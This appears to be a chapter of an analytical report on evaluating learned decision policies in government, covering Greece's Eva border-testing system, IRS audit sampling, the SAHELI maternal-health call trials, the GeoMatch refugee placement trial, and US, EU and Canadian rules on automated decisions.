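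Laboratories took up to two days to return results, so an uncertain type could have kept its high score all day and used up too many tests. To prevent this, Eva reduced a type's uncertainty after allocating each test, as if an average result had already arrived. In a second paper, *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*, Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues use data from 1 September to show the effect. Eva tested nearly all travellers of a type with 2.89 infections per 1,000 and very few of a type with 0.54. Without the adjustment, it would have tested only about 30% of the first type and over half of the second.

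Finally, Eva picked individual travellers at random within each type at each point of entry. The designers tuned the scores so that every type with enough arrivals received at least 500 tests a fortnight. For most of the season, about 40% of tests went to travellers whom a policy of testing only the types with the highest estimates would have skipped. Some collaborators thought these exploratory tests were wasteful until the designers used charts to show them that a moderate estimate with a wide margin of error could hide a serious outbreak.

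### Starting without a trial

Greece readmitted tourists on 1 July 2020. From then on, according to *Does tourism affect the long term course of COVID-19 pandemic*, staff tested selected arrivals based partly on how the disease was spreading in the countries they had come from. The government had originally proposed testing at random. Eva's designers ran a pilot before the August launch and used the data to estimate how many infections would be found at each point of entry with more or fewer tests. These estimates helped officials decide which laboratories should serve which points of entry. The designers' papers report no trial comparing Eva with random testing before August, so officials had little direct evidence that Eva would do better.

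Starting anyway was more reasonable for Eva than it would have been for a lockdown or let-burn policy. Greece was going to test only a fraction of travellers regardless, so the main danger was that Eva would find fewer infections than random testing with the same number of tests. Results came back within two days, and officials could have switched to random testing quickly. A traveller selected unnecessarily lost a day or two to self-isolation. Nobody can undo a fire that has burned a town, and a government may not know for months whether a lockdown did more good than harm. Eva still carried some risk, since an infected traveller who went untested could start an outbreak.

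### Estimating what other policies would have found

After the season, the team knew how many infections Eva had found. They used importance weighting, which they call inverse propensity weighting, to estimate how many another policy would have found. In an invented example, 10,000 travellers arrive and there are 1,700 tests. Eva tests 800 of the 1,000 travellers from country A and finds 8 infections. It tests 900 of the 9,000 from country B and finds 2. Random testing would have given every traveller a 17% chance of a test, instead of 80% for country A and 10% for country B, so each infection from A counts as 17/80 and each from B as 17/10. The estimate for random testing is 1.7 + 3.4, or 5.1 infections, about half of Eva's 10.

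The table shows how many infected travellers Eva found for each one the alternative policy would have found with the same number of tests. The last three policies set each traveller's chance of being tested in proportion to a published figure for their home country.

| Alternative policy | August and September | October |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1.85 | 1.36 |
| Cases per head | 1.45 | 1.09 |
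| Deaths per head | 1.37 | 1.13 |
| Share of tests that were positive | 1.25 | 1.14 |

These estimates are far more credible than those for the AI Clinician, although both depend on weighting. Within each type, travellers were selected for testing at random, so there was little room for hidden confounding. Border agents chose only 0.6% of arrivals for testing using their own judgement, and the team excluded those travellers. Each traveller faced a single decision, so the weights did not multiply over a long sequence. Eva's exploratory tests also provided overlap, because they included some travellers from types that seemed safe.

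The selection probabilities were partly estimated, because many people filed a form and never travelled, and the team had to estimate how many of each type arrived. They also calculated testing rates by country, even where Eva had tested a risky city more heavily than the rest of its country. Bastani and colleagues say their estimates remain unbiased, but this shortcut treats the city's infections as typical of the whole country, which makes the alternatives to Eva look better than they were. The error is probably small, because Eva separated out only a few places.

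Chance adds more uncertainty to these estimates. The team estimated that random testing would have found 54.1% as many infections as Eva in the peak season, with a standard error of 8.7 points. Within two standard errors of that estimate, Eva found between about 1.4 and 2.7 times as many infections as random testing would have. In October, the policies based on public data would have found 87% to 92% as many infections as Eva, with standard errors of 10 to 12 points, so they may have been just as good. The team calculated these errors cautiously, so the true uncertainty may be smaller.

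Some coverage gave a higher figure than the Eva paper's average of 1.85 for the season. Low (2021), in *Greek AI 2 to 4 Times More Accurate At Asymptomatic Travellers*, reposted a summary from the journal Nature that said Eva detected two to four times as many infected travellers as random testing during the peak season. The Eva paper gives that range as the most Eva achieved during peak travel.

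### How demanding the comparisons were

In a later chapter, *Reinforcement Learning for Public Health*, Bastani, Drakopoulos and Gupta call random testing "a weak benchmark". The policies based on public data are a more demanding benchmark, but the data were poor. Published figures described a country's general population, whereas Eva's results came from travellers to Greece. German travellers, for example, were younger than German adults in general. Public case counts also typically lagged infections among travellers by nine days.

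To check whether more sophisticated use of the public data would have helped, the team trained models to identify countries where more than 0.5% of travellers were infected. Models using case, death and testing figures ranked a high-risk country above a low-risk one 50% to 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Allowing for fixed differences between countries raised this to 62%. The test may understate how useful the public data were, because the team used Eva's own uncertain estimates to decide which countries were high-risk.

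The evaluation lacks a useful comparison with a simple policy based on Greece's own border results, such as testing travellers from whichever countries had the highest share of positives in the past fortnight. It is therefore unclear how much of Eva's advantage came from its method of allocating tests and how much from having recent results from the relevant travellers. Eva's records could support a rough estimate, but it would overstate the simple policy's performance, because that policy would be using information from Eva's exploratory tests.

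### Why the advantage shrank in October

Fewer tourists came in October, so the share of arrivals tested rose from about 18% to 31%. Random testing of 18% of travellers finds about 18% of infections, so a perfect policy could find at most 5.4 times as many. At 31% the limit is 3.2 times, and with enough tests for everyone, all policies find the same infections. An agency with plentiful resources should therefore not expect the gain a targeted policy achieved when they were scarce.

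If random testing would have found about 18% of infected travellers in the peak season, the same rough arithmetic implies that Eva found about 34% and the other two-thirds entered Greece without a test.

### Infections found and infections prevented

The team measured infections found at the border, but the testing was meant to prevent infections inside Greece. Travellers who tested positive went into quarantine and officials traced their contacts, so finding more infected travellers very probably prevented some spread. The evaluation did not estimate how much, which depends on how many people each traveller would have infected. One of the developers said "I believe we saved lives" in an announcement from USC (2021), the university where two of the designers worked. That may be true, but the evaluation does not show it. Greece's return to lockdown at the end of the season does not show that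 Eva failed either, since most infected people in a country catch the virus from other residents.

The paper also reports only ratios, to keep infection numbers confidential. With about 5,400 tests a day and 2 positives per 1,000 tests, Eva would have found about 11 infected travellers a day in the peak season, compared with about 6 for random testing.

Eva's estimates also informed decisions to *grey-list* countries, which meant that their travellers had to show a negative test before arrival. The team estimated that early grey-listing kept out additional infected travellers, equal in number to 6.7% of those Eva found. This figure depends on more assumptions than the testing ratios, because the choice of countries to grey-list was not random. The team fitted one model to predict how many people would have come from each country without the requirement, and another to predict how many of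 them would have been infected. A week after grey-listing, arrivals were 39% below the prediction and prevalence was 44% below. For a country that would have sent 1,000 travellers a day with a prevalence of 0.5%, these reductions would cut infected arrivals from 5 a day to about 1.7.

The team then assumed that without Eva, Greece would have grey-listed the same countries nine days later, because that was the typical delay in public data. Their standard error of 1.2 points accounts for prediction errors in the models but not for this assumption. The benefit would be about half as large if officials would otherwise have acted after four or five days, and larger if they would never have acted on some countries.

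A Nature editorial, *Greece used AI to curb COVID* (2021), accepted that Eva's creators had achieved their aim, but called for discussion of "sensible limits" on the decisions an algorithm makes in a crisis. Greece had set some limits, since officials controlled the testing budgets and made the grey-listing decisions, but the algorithm alone allocated the tests.

Another concern is that the people who built Eva also evaluated it. They have published their code and a grouped version of the data, but reproducing the exact results requires detailed records that privacy law protects. Outside researchers must apply to a Greek ministry for access to those records.

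### Random selection in tax audits

Tax agencies also have to choose between finding as many problems as possible and measuring how common problems are. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has used separate audits for each. It audits about 15,000 randomly sampled returns a year to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, and selects other returns because they seem likely to understate the tax owed. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a single policy could do both.

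Their method, *adaptive bin sampling*, predicts how much tax each return under-reports and groups returns with similar predictions into bins. It picks a bin at random, with higher odds for bins with larger predictions, and then picks a return at random from that bin. Every return has a known chance of selection, so analysts can weight the audit results to estimate under-reporting among all taxpayers.

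The researchers replayed random audits from 2006 to 2014, with each method choosing 600 returns a year from more than 10,000. The table shows the tax recovered, the bias and spread of the estimate of average under-reporting, and the share of audits that found less than $200.

| Method | Tax recovered | Bias | Spread over repeated runs | Audits finding almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always audit the highest predictions | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
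| Audit mostly the highest predictions and some at random, then estimate with a model | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Audit entirely at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Adaptive bin sampling recovered about 5% less tax than always auditing the highest predictions. It nearly eliminated the bias, but its estimates varied widely. Its typical error, which combines bias and spread, was about 31%, compared with 19% for always auditing the highest predictions and 10% for the mixed method. Another setting of adaptive bin sampling cut the spread to 24.5% but recovered $1 million less. Henderson and colleagues argue that many agencies still can't accept the model-based estimates, because nothing guarantees that their bias will stay small. Federal guidance from 2018 required statistically valid estimates of improper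 payments, though guidance from 2021 gave agencies more discretion.

The test used returns that the IRS had already audited. The researchers wrote that the IRS was drawing on their findings to improve audit selection but would not use any of the paper's models directly. They did not measure how changing audit policy would affect people's willingness to evade tax.

### Deliberate randomness in routine decisions

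Other agencies can create similar records by sometimes choosing at random between two acceptable actions, as suggested earlier for fire dispatch plans. Suppose an office makes 20,000 similar decisions a year and takes the less common action in a random 5% of them. After a year it has about 1,000 records of that action. Because the cases were chosen at random, analysts can use these records to evaluate policies that nobody had thought of when the decisions were made. If the less common action costs an extra $100 per case, the records cost about $100,000.

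The approach suits single decisions with quick results, because few records would match a policy's choices over a long sequence of decisions. Staff also have to follow the random draw. If they often override it in cases that worry them, hidden confounding returns unless the agency records both the draw and the override.

A lottery also burdens the people it selects. More than half of the random audits in the tax study found almost nothing, and the IRS's research audits examine a return nearly line by line. Critics have objected to imposing that on taxpayers who have done nothing wrong. But a lottery gives similar people the same chance of selection and can reveal problems in groups that officials assume are safe. This argument is strongest when the burden is small, as it was for most Greek travellers. These benefits can't justify a lottery when staff have good reason to expect serious harm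 from one of the options, such as letting a fire burn near a town.

Eva gave travellers in the same group equal odds of a test, but the odds varied widely between countries, which may be unfair. An agency needs a lawful reason for using a characteristic like the country a traveller comes from. It may also lack the data to check for unfairness. Henderson and colleagues note that the IRS may not hold data on race or ethnicity, which makes it hard to check whether audits fall more heavily on some groups.

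Detailed records also threaten privacy, even without names. Bastani and colleagues give the example of a day when only one woman in her thirties arrives from the Gozo region of Malta. Anyone with the airline's passenger list could work out her test result. The Greek team therefore asked for little personal information and left out occupation, although it might have helped predict infection. The missing information matters less for later evaluation when travelers are selected at random, because analysts who know the odds of selection don't need a record of everything else that could have influenced who was tested.

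## Randomised trials of learned allocation policies

Eva's designers could only estimate how many infections other policies would have found. A randomised trial measures the difference between policies directly, by assigning people to groups at random and applying a different policy to each group. The longest series of such trials comes from SAHELI, a project that researchers from Google and Harvard ran from 2020 to 2025 with ARMMAN, the Indian charity whose records Behari and colleagues used in their simulation. ARMMAN is not a government agency, but like many agencies it has to ration its staff's time.

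Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues report in *Decisions and Deployment* (2026) that about 22% of the women who enrol for a programme's recorded health messages drop out within three months. Each week, SAHELI selects women for health workers to phone and encourage to keep listening.

### Restless bandits and the Whittle index

SAHELI models this choice as a *restless bandit*, a term that comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits. Each woman is an arm, and pulling an arm means calling her. The charity can call only a few women a week. The arms are restless because a woman's habits can change whether or not anyone calls her. A woman counts as engaged in a given week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, and each engaged week earns a reward of 1.

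Calculating the best policy for the whole group is impractical, because 7,000 women can be in $2^{7000}$ combinations of states. SAHELI instead gives each woman a score called the *Whittle index* and calls the women with the highest scores. If the charity were paid for every week it left a woman uncalled, her index would be the smallest payment that made leaving her alone as good as calling her.

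The index is easy to work out if calls affect only women who are not engaged. Let $p$ be the chance that such a woman listens next week without a call, $a$ the chance if she gets one, and $q$ the chance that an engaged woman keeps listening. Being engaged is worth 1 this week, plus whatever advantage lasts into the next, so its total advantage $D$ satisfies

$$D = 1 + \gamma(q-p)D, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad D = \frac{1}{1-\gamma(q-p)}$$

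A call raises the chance of gaining that advantage next week by $a-p$, so the index is

$$W = \gamma\,(a-p)\,D$$

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and two women have stopped listening. A call would raise the first woman's chance of listening next week from 40% to 70%, but once listening, she has only a 50% chance of continuing each week. Her index is 0.30. A call would raise the second woman's chance from 10% to 30%, but once listening, she has a 90% chance of continuing each week. Her index is 0.64, so she gets the call. A policy that looked only one week ahead would call the first woman. In simulations in *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021), such a policy sometimes did worse than choosing at random.

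Nobody knows these probabilities for a woman who has just enrolled. For the first trial, the researchers sorted 4,238 earlier participants into 40 clusters by how their listening changed when nobody called. They pooled the records in each cluster to estimate the effect of a call, then used details such as age, education and income to assign each new woman to a cluster.

### The 2021 pilot

The pilot randomly assigned 23,003 women to three groups. Women in the first group received calls from ARMMAN only if they asked for one. In the second, staff followed a rota, calling women in the order they had enrolled. In the third, staff followed the learned policy, calling the women with the highest index. Staff made about 225 calls a week to each of the second and third groups for seven weeks, enough to reach a fifth of each group. The callers did not know which group a woman belonged to.

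Mate and colleagues counted engagement drops by subtracting the number of women engaged each week from the number engaged at the start, then adding up the weekly differences. The group without calls had 1,944 drops. The rota prevented 101 of them, or 5% (p = 0.74), and the learned policy prevented 622, or 32% (p = 0.044). The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two policies were equally good. The learned policy had 28% fewer drops than the rota (p = 0.098). Mate and colleagues call that result significant, but its p-value is above the usual 0.05 threshold.

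The 32% cut in drops corresponds to an increase of less than 3% in engaged weeks. About 3,600 women in each group were engaged at the start, so the group without calls had roughly 23,700 engaged weeks in total, compared with 622 more in the group with calls.

The rota group matters because a comparison with no calls combines the effect of calling with the effect of choosing whom to call. Suppose every call prevented 0.4 drops, whoever received it. The pilot's roughly 1,575 calls would then prevent about 630 drops whether staff chose recipients using the learned policy, the rota or a random draw. If the only comparison group received no calls, the learned policy would look clearly successful even though its choice of recipients had prevented no additional drops.

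In the pilot, the rota's calls achieved little, which suggests that the choice of women mattered. But the rota was easy to beat, because 36% of its calls in the first week went to women who were already listening, while all of the learned policy's calls went to women who were not engaged. The pilot did not test a policy of calling only women who had stopped listening, in order of enrolment, which might have achieved much of the same gain without machine learning.

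### Follow-up studies and a second learned policy

Two follow-up field studies with newer training data did not repeat the pilot's result (Verma, Verma and colleagues, 2023, *Decision-Focused Evaluation*). The first, in January 2022, covered 44,000 women, and the second, in May, covered 15,000. The learned policy did not prevent a significant number of drops compared with no calls in either study. ARMMAN put the system into routine use in April 2022, between the two studies. *Decisions and Deployment*, the project's five-year overview, omits both results from its account of the field trials, so an official who read only the overview would think the policy worked more consistently than it did.

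The next trial compared two ways of learning the index. The *two-stage* method, which the project had used until then, predicts each woman's probabilities as accurately as possible and then calculates her index from them. *Decision-focused learning* adjusts the predictions to maximise the value of the resulting policy, as estimated by off-policy evaluation on past records. Its predictions can be worse for women who would never get a call if that improves the choice among those who might.

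The researchers assigned 9,000 women to three equal groups. Two groups each received 300 calls a week for six weeks, one using decision-focused learning to select whom to call and the other using the two-stage method. The third group received no calls and had 1,765 drops. The decision-focused group had 560 fewer drops than this (31%), and the two-stage group had 181 fewer (10%). Both groups received the same number of calls, so the difference between them is due to which women were called or to chance. No group was called in order of enrolment, so the trial does not show whether either method was better than doing that.

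### Did the calls change health behaviour?

Earlier trials measured listening rather than health. *Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 trial with 34,453 women that looked for changes in what they knew and did. In one half of the group, a policy trained with decision-focused learning chose which women to call. The other half received no calls. Health workers later asked women who had given birth 23 survey questions. The researchers compared women who had answered a call with women in the no-call group whom the policy would have chosen.

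They highlight three questions.

| Survey answer | No calls | Learned calls | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking iron tablets after delivery | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
| Taking calcium tablets after delivery | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
| Baby weighed at least 2.5 kg | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |

An increase of five or six percentage points in supplement use would be valuable for such a cheap service, but the evidence for it is weak. With 23 questions, chance would produce about one p-value below 0.05, and this survey had two. A standard correction for this many questions would require a p-value of about 0.002, which none of the three results reached. The figures also come from only two of the trial's three cohorts. The third showed no significant difference, and Dasgupta and colleagues attribute this to the women in that cohort already listening more.

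The researchers treat the answer about birth weight as a sign of what mothers know, but they count it as correct only if the baby weighed 2.5 kg or more. A mother who accurately reported a lighter baby would score zero. When asked directly whether they knew the weight, 99% of women in both groups said yes.

The two groups were also chosen slightly differently. Of the 4,495 women selected for a call, 1,026 did not pick up, and the researchers left them out of the survey. They could not remove the women who would have missed a call from the no-call group, because nobody had tried to call them. Women who answer an unexpected call may be easier to reach and better placed to follow advice. Both groups had to answer the survey call, which removes some of this difference but probably not all of it. An earlier survey, *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions* (2024), kept the women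 who missed their calls, which makes the average effect smaller but preserves the fair comparison that randomisation creates. It found no significant effect on behaviour.

The survey also relied on women's own reports. The interviewers did not know who had received a call, so they could not favour either group. But a woman who remembers a friendly health worker may be more inclined to say she followed the messages' advice. Pharmacy records or tablet counts for a small random sample would have provided a check on these reports.

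### How well offline tests predicted the results

*Decision-Focused Evaluation* describes three field studies that allow a rare comparison between a model's accuracy and its results in use. The studies with the smallest prediction errors did not prevent the most drops, which suggests that accurate predictions do not necessarily lead to good decisions.

| Study | Average prediction error | Ranking error | Field result |
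|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | 0.382 | 0.436 | Best |
| January 2022 | 0.451 | 0.495 | Worst |
| May 2022 | 0.345 | 0.486 | Between the two |

The prediction error measures how far the model's probabilities were from women's later behaviour. It was smallest in May 2022, when the calls had no significant effect. The ranking error covers only the 200 women with the highest predicted index. It measures the difference between each woman's predicted rank and the rank her later behaviour would have given her, as a share of the whole group. Ordering the three studies by ranking error gives the same order as their field results.

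The match is encouraging but weak evidence, because a meaningless measure would put three studies in the right order one time in six, and the researchers considered several measures before choosing this one. The size of the errors is more informative. A random ranking would have an error just under 0.5, so in both 2022 studies the model's top 200 were about as good as a random selection. The true errors may be smaller, because more than 80% of the women never received a call and the researchers had to estimate the effect of a call from similar women.

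The comparison of field results may also be flawed. The researchers adjusted for the number of calls and list 125 calls a week for the pilot, but the pilot's report gives 225. If they used the lower figure, the adjustment overstated the pilot's results.

An agency could not have used the ranking error to predict any of these results, because calculating it requires data from the trial itself. The agency could calculate the same measure on an earlier period that the model had not seen, but the drop in performance between 2021 and 2022 suggests that the result might soon be out of date.

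Offline tests were a better guide to which learning method would do better. *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) compared decision-focused learning with the two-stage method using simulation and importance weighting, partly on records from the pilot's rota group. Decision-focused learning performed well in simulation and later beat the two-stage method in the 9,000-woman trial. This one correct prediction concerned which policy was better, not how much good either would do.

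### Why allocation trials are hard to analyse

Under an allocation policy, whether a woman gets a call depends on who else is in her group, because only the women with the highest indices that week are called. Adding one woman with a high index pushes another off the list. In an ordinary drug trial, one patient's treatment does not depend on the other patients. Strictly speaking, a trial of allocation policies with thousands of women provides only one independent observation of each policy, so standard formulas for statistical error, which assume independent observations, may not be valid.

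A second difficulty is that each policy treats few people. Suppose each group has 10,000 women, each policy can call 500, and a call raises a woman's chance of listening from 50% to 60%. The group average rises by only 0.5 percentage points. The difference between two group averages has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the trial would probably miss the effect. Most of this random variation comes from the 9,500 women in each group whom nobody called.

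Boehmer, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Index-Based Treatment Allocation*, leave those women out. They calculate the index for everyone in the no-call group, identify the women whom the policy would have called, and compare them with the women it did call:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{m}\left(\sum_{\text{called}} R_i - \sum_{\text{would have been called}} R_i\right)$$

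Here $m$ is the number of calls and $R_i$ is a woman's total reward. The example now compares two sets of 500 women. The standard error rises to about 3.2 points, but the effect is 10 points, so the trial would probably detect it. Boehmer and colleagues prove that this estimator gives valid confidence intervals in large trials with a single round of calls, despite the shared limit. In their simulations, the intervals were usually about a third as wide as those from comparing whole groups.

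They then reanalysed the 9,000-woman trial and could not establish that the two-stage policy's calls had a positive average effect. For decision-focused learning, the lower end of the 95% interval was close to zero. The effect was clearer among women whom that policy called in the first five weeks. By the end of the trial, staff had called 60% of each group, so the later calls went to women with lower priority. The 31% reduction is therefore less certain than it looks, and a trial with fewer calls might have given stronger evidence.

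Mate, Wilder and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Policy Evaluation for Randomized Trials of Algorithmic Resource Allocation*, reduce the same noise by hypothetically swapping participants between groups. Suppose a woman in the learned group and a woman in the rota group both received no call, and neither would have received one if they had swapped groups. Swapping them would have left every call unchanged, so the outcomes under the swapped assignment are also known. The estimator averages the results over all such swaps. It is right on average and never has more variance than the simple comparison. In simulations based on tuberculosis records, one trial analysed this way was as precise as 2 to 13 trials analysed in the usual way.

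For the pilot, the reassignment estimator gave 815 drops prevented instead of 622. The higher figure is probably closer to the truth, but the true number is unknown and the method does not provide a confidence interval. Neither estimator can show that the learned policy is better than a rota if the trial had no rota group.

Both methods assume that one person's treatment affects others only through the shared limit. This is plausible for phone calls about pregnancy, though sisters or neighbours may pass on advice. When spillovers are larger, researchers can randomise whole groups, such as classrooms or villages, so that most people who influence one another are under the same policy.

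### Refugee placement in Switzerland

Switzerland distributes refugees among its 26 cantons according to quotas, and where they live affects their chances of finding work. From January 2020 to June 2023, the State Secretariat for Migration ran a trial of GeoMatch, a program that uses a learned policy to recommend a canton for each case, meaning a family or a single person. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 2,000 cases.

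GeoMatch predicts how much of the next three years a refugee would spend in work in each canton, using a few facts such as age, nationality and native language. It then recommends a canton that should raise total employment while keeping places free for later arrivals who may need them more. GeoMatch is a learned policy, although it uses prediction and optimisation instead of reinforcement learning. In the comparison group, the software picked a canton at random within the same quotas, roughly as the normal procedure does. Placement officers saw both kinds of recommendation in the same format and followed 97% of them.

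To limit interference, the researchers gave each group its own identical set of cantonal quotas. If both groups had drawn on the same ten places in a canton with plenty of jobs, the algorithm might have filled eight and left only two for the comparison group, which would then have done worse because of the trial itself. With separate quotas, the algorithm could succeed only by matching people to cantons better, not by sending more people to the strongest job markets. Refugees in the two groups could still compete for the same jobs, but with 2,000 cases spread over more than three years, this effect was probably small.

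Adults in the comparison group worked in 22.3% of months over three years. GeoMatch raised this by 2.2 percentage points (95% interval 0.05 to 4.33). After three years, the share of cases with at least one adult in work was 5.2 points higher than the comparison group's 47.7%. Because GeoMatch was compared with the existing procedure, these gains measure the benefit of the targeting itself, which most of the SAHELI trials could not measure.

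The average combines two periods with different results. Bansak and colleagues found no detectable effect for refugees placed in 2020 and 2021, but a gain of 3.9 points for those placed in 2022 and 2023. They suggest that the pandemic disrupted the job market patterns the model had learned. They had warned of this possibility before seeing the outcomes, but they had not planned to compare the two periods, so the comparison is weaker evidence than the overall result. The model predicted gains in both periods, so officials could not have learned from its forecasts that the early recommendations were not working.

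Until this trial, every published estimate of the method's benefits came from applying it to past placements. The Immigration Policy Lab (2019) reported that GeoMatch, which its own researchers developed, would have raised employment in a Swiss sample from 15% to 26%, an increase of 73%. The trial's main result was an increase of about 10%, much less than an agency relying on the earlier estimate would have expected. The two figures are not directly comparable, because they are based on different samples and measures, and the trial imposed strict quotas and gave the algorithm only half the places.

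The Swiss result also took a long time. The trial started in January 2020 and its results appeared in September 2026, by which time the researchers had developed better versions of the software. Resettlement bodies in the United States and the Netherlands had started their own pilots in 2023 and 2024, according to LMU Munich's *Refugee Integration through Algorithmic Location Matching*. Measuring employment after one year would have been quicker but misleading, because the two Swiss groups had nearly identical employment rates throughout the first year.

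### Partial trials for fires and epidemics

An agency could not run a trial like these for an entire wildfire or lockdown policy, but it could test parts of one if staff consider both options acceptable and the results appear soon enough to measure.

| Decision | What the agency could randomise | What the trial would miss |
|---|---|---|
| How many crews to send first to a low-risk fire | Which plan each dispatch district follows each fortnight | Extreme fires |
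| Where to station aircraft on ordinary days | The day's plan | Days when every aircraft is in use |
| Whether to let a remote fire burn in mild weather | Fires that managers consider safe either way | Fires near towns, and changes in fuel over decades |
| Who gets tests, vaccine reminders or home visits | Households or neighbourhoods | Spread between neighbourhoods |
| When to lift a mild restriction as cases fall | The order in which distant regions lift it | How people behave at the height of an epidemic |

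In 2026 the US government adopted a presumption of full suppression, which currently rules out the trial of letting remote fires burn. The other trials would mostly require districts or regions to cooperate.

Randomising by district keeps fires that share crews under the same plan, but each fire adds less information, because fires in one district share weather, terrain and managers and so resemble one another. If $m$ is the number of fires in each district and $\rho$ measures how alike they are, the trial needs $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times as many fires as one that randomises each fire separately. With 100 fires per district and a $\rho$ of 0.05, that is about six times. The trial described at the start, which would detect a fall from 2% to 1% in the share of fires that escape, would need nearly 14,000 fires under each policy instead of 2,300. Switching each district between plans every fortnight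 reduces the number needed, because analysts can compare the district with itself.

Neighbouring districts also lend each other crews. The agency could use the Swiss solution and reserve a separate pool of crews for each plan, but only in quiet periods. During a bad week, no manager should keep a crew from a dangerous fire to protect an experiment. The agency would have to set out in advance when the trial stops, and count any fire that triggered a stop under the plan in use when the fire started.

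Randomising whole seasons is less useful. Ten years would give five seasons under each policy, and a single severe drought could decide the result.

During an epidemic, agencies can more easily randomise the order in which regions relax a restriction than whether regions impose one. Officials often lift restrictions in stages already, and a lottery would prevent the regions with the fewest cases from always going first. The regions would need to be far enough apart that few people travel between them, and the trial would have to finish before a new variant changed the comparison. A lottery for lockdowns during a surge would not be acceptable, because leaving regions open could cause deaths.

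## What laws, guidance and modelling standards require before use

An agency that wants to adopt a learned policy, or try part of one, must also follow its government's rules on automated decisions. It would probably start by using the policy to advise officials, and the United States, the European Union and Canada have different rules for such advice.

### Rules for policies that only advise

The main American text is the Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) usually known as M-25-21. It binds federal agencies, not states. OMB's definition of AI includes reinforcement learning and sets no minimum complexity, but it excludes rules that officials write by hand. The Oregon policy would fit on one page, but it would probably qualify because a computer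 tuned its 14 thresholds.

The strict requirements apply only to "high-impact" AI, whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it serves as a principal basis for safety-critical functions of emergency services. A use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees it, so the test is how much the decision depends on the AI's output.

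In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) told agencies how it applies this test to hiring. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), OPM generally doesn't consider AI output a principal basis if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that a tool can strongly influence an outcome without being subject to the safeguards. OPM's argument would be weak if a fire agency used it for let-burn advice, because a manager can check today's wind and fuel but can't independently review a simulator's estimate of fires thirty years from now.

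The AI Act (European Union, 2024) instead lists high-risk uses, which include deciding who receives essential public benefits and services, and dispatching emergency responders or setting their priorities. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that these uses remain high-risk even when a human makes the decision.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) apply the dispatch category to wildfires. A system that clearly recommends how to allocate staff to contain a fire is high-risk, even if it only supports human decisions. A system that advises letting a live fire burn is therefore probably high-risk too, although the Commission's examples concern sending crews, not holding them back. A tool that interprets weather risks before a probable emergency is exempt if analysts and a commander will evaluate its output. Simulators for training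 responders and fire-spread forecasts with no link to dispatch fall outside the category. The draft is not binding, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

Greece's border-testing system would probably be high-risk too, because the Act separately lists systems that assess the health risk posed by people entering the EU. But no entry clearly covers a policy that recommends restrictions for a whole region, so the high-risk rules may not apply to a lockdown policy.

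These rules do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union set 2 December 2027 as the start date for the listed uses. If a public authority's system is already in use by then, its provider and the authority have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless the design changes significantly after the start date.

The Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers tools that assist an official's judgement as well as those that replace it. It applies to administrative decisions, meaning those that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. A rule for allocating housing fits that description, but a decision to let a forest fire burn may not, because it is not about any particular person.

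### Testing, review and waivers

For high-impact AI, American agencies must conduct tests that reflect "expected real-world outcomes" and write an impact assessment. The assessment must compare the expected benefits with the agency's existing process, so beating an artificially weak rule in a simulator would not be enough. Someone at the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk. If a vendor keeps its code secret, OMB requires the agency to test the system in other ways, such as by sending it cases and observing the results. For a fire policy, the cases could be invented fires with one feature changed at a time.

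An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer has to justify the waiver in writing, report it to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency normally has to publish a summary. Small, short pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if the chief AI officer certifies them, but agencies should still follow the practices where they can. People who may interact with the AI in a pilot should be able to opt out "when possible". Because of that qualifier, an agency could still use the exemption for a let-burn fire, even though residents downwind cannot opt out of the smoke.

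Agencies have complied unevenly. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that, after the 3 April 2026 deadline, NASA had not completed the independent review of its only high-impact use. It also reports that the Department of Energy had reclassified two uses as not high-impact, exempting them from the requirements, and had waived the independent review for another. An official should therefore ask to see the test results instead of assuming an approved system has passed meaningful tests.

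Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must test it against measures and thresholds set in advance. Providers of dispatch and public benefits systems assess their own compliance, and an agency that builds its own system counts as the provider. Public bodies must also assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. To protect life or health, a national authority can allow a system to be used before the compliance assessment is complete. In an emergency, civil protection agencies can start using a system and request permission afterwards.

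Canada sets stricter requirements for projects with higher stakes. Departments complete the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, which assigns the project a level from 1 to 4. Under the government's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, projects at level 2 or above need a peer review. The Treasury Board of Canada requires departments to publish the review or a plain-language summary before the system goes into use. This gives outsiders a chance to find a weak evaluation before the system affects anyone, which neither the American nor the European rules guarantee.

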